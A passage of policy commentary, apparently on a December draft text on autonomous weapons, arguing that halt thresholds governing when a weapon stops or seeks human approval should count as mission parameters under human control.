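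In ordinary military use, "mission parameters" would probably mean the target, area and duration of an attack, while a halt threshold looks more like an internal software setting. The best argument for counting it as a mission parameter comes from another clause in the December draft, under which states should limit the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Raising the ship's threshold from 1.0 to 2.15 lets about 1,450 more engagements in every 10,000 continue without a human decision. A change with that effect should need the same human control as a change to the area or duration.

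Even on this reading, the December clause would cover only changes the weapon makes by itself. It would stop software from raising its own threshold after a run of false halts, but it wouldn't stop a captain from doing so, or a crew from raising it a little every week. A separate clause calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, whoever makes them. A large change to the threshold would probably qualify, but small weekly increases might not.

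The clause could also prevent useful adjustments. If the threshold is a mission parameter, a weapon could not make itself much more sensitive when its data become unfamiliar, unless approving the change in advance counts as human intervention. States could allow such changes within limits that people have approved and testers have checked.

The draft also says people should be able to deactivate a weapon in good time, "and/or" that the weapon should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition with a self-destruct timer might satisfy this even if nobody could stop it after launch. The clause doesn't require a weapon to halt when its information becomes unreliable, and sets no limit on missed anomalies.

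The experts could settle much of this by defining mission parameters to include any threshold that determines when a weapon must stop or ask for human approval. States would still choose the number, but they would find it harder to treat that choice as purely technical.
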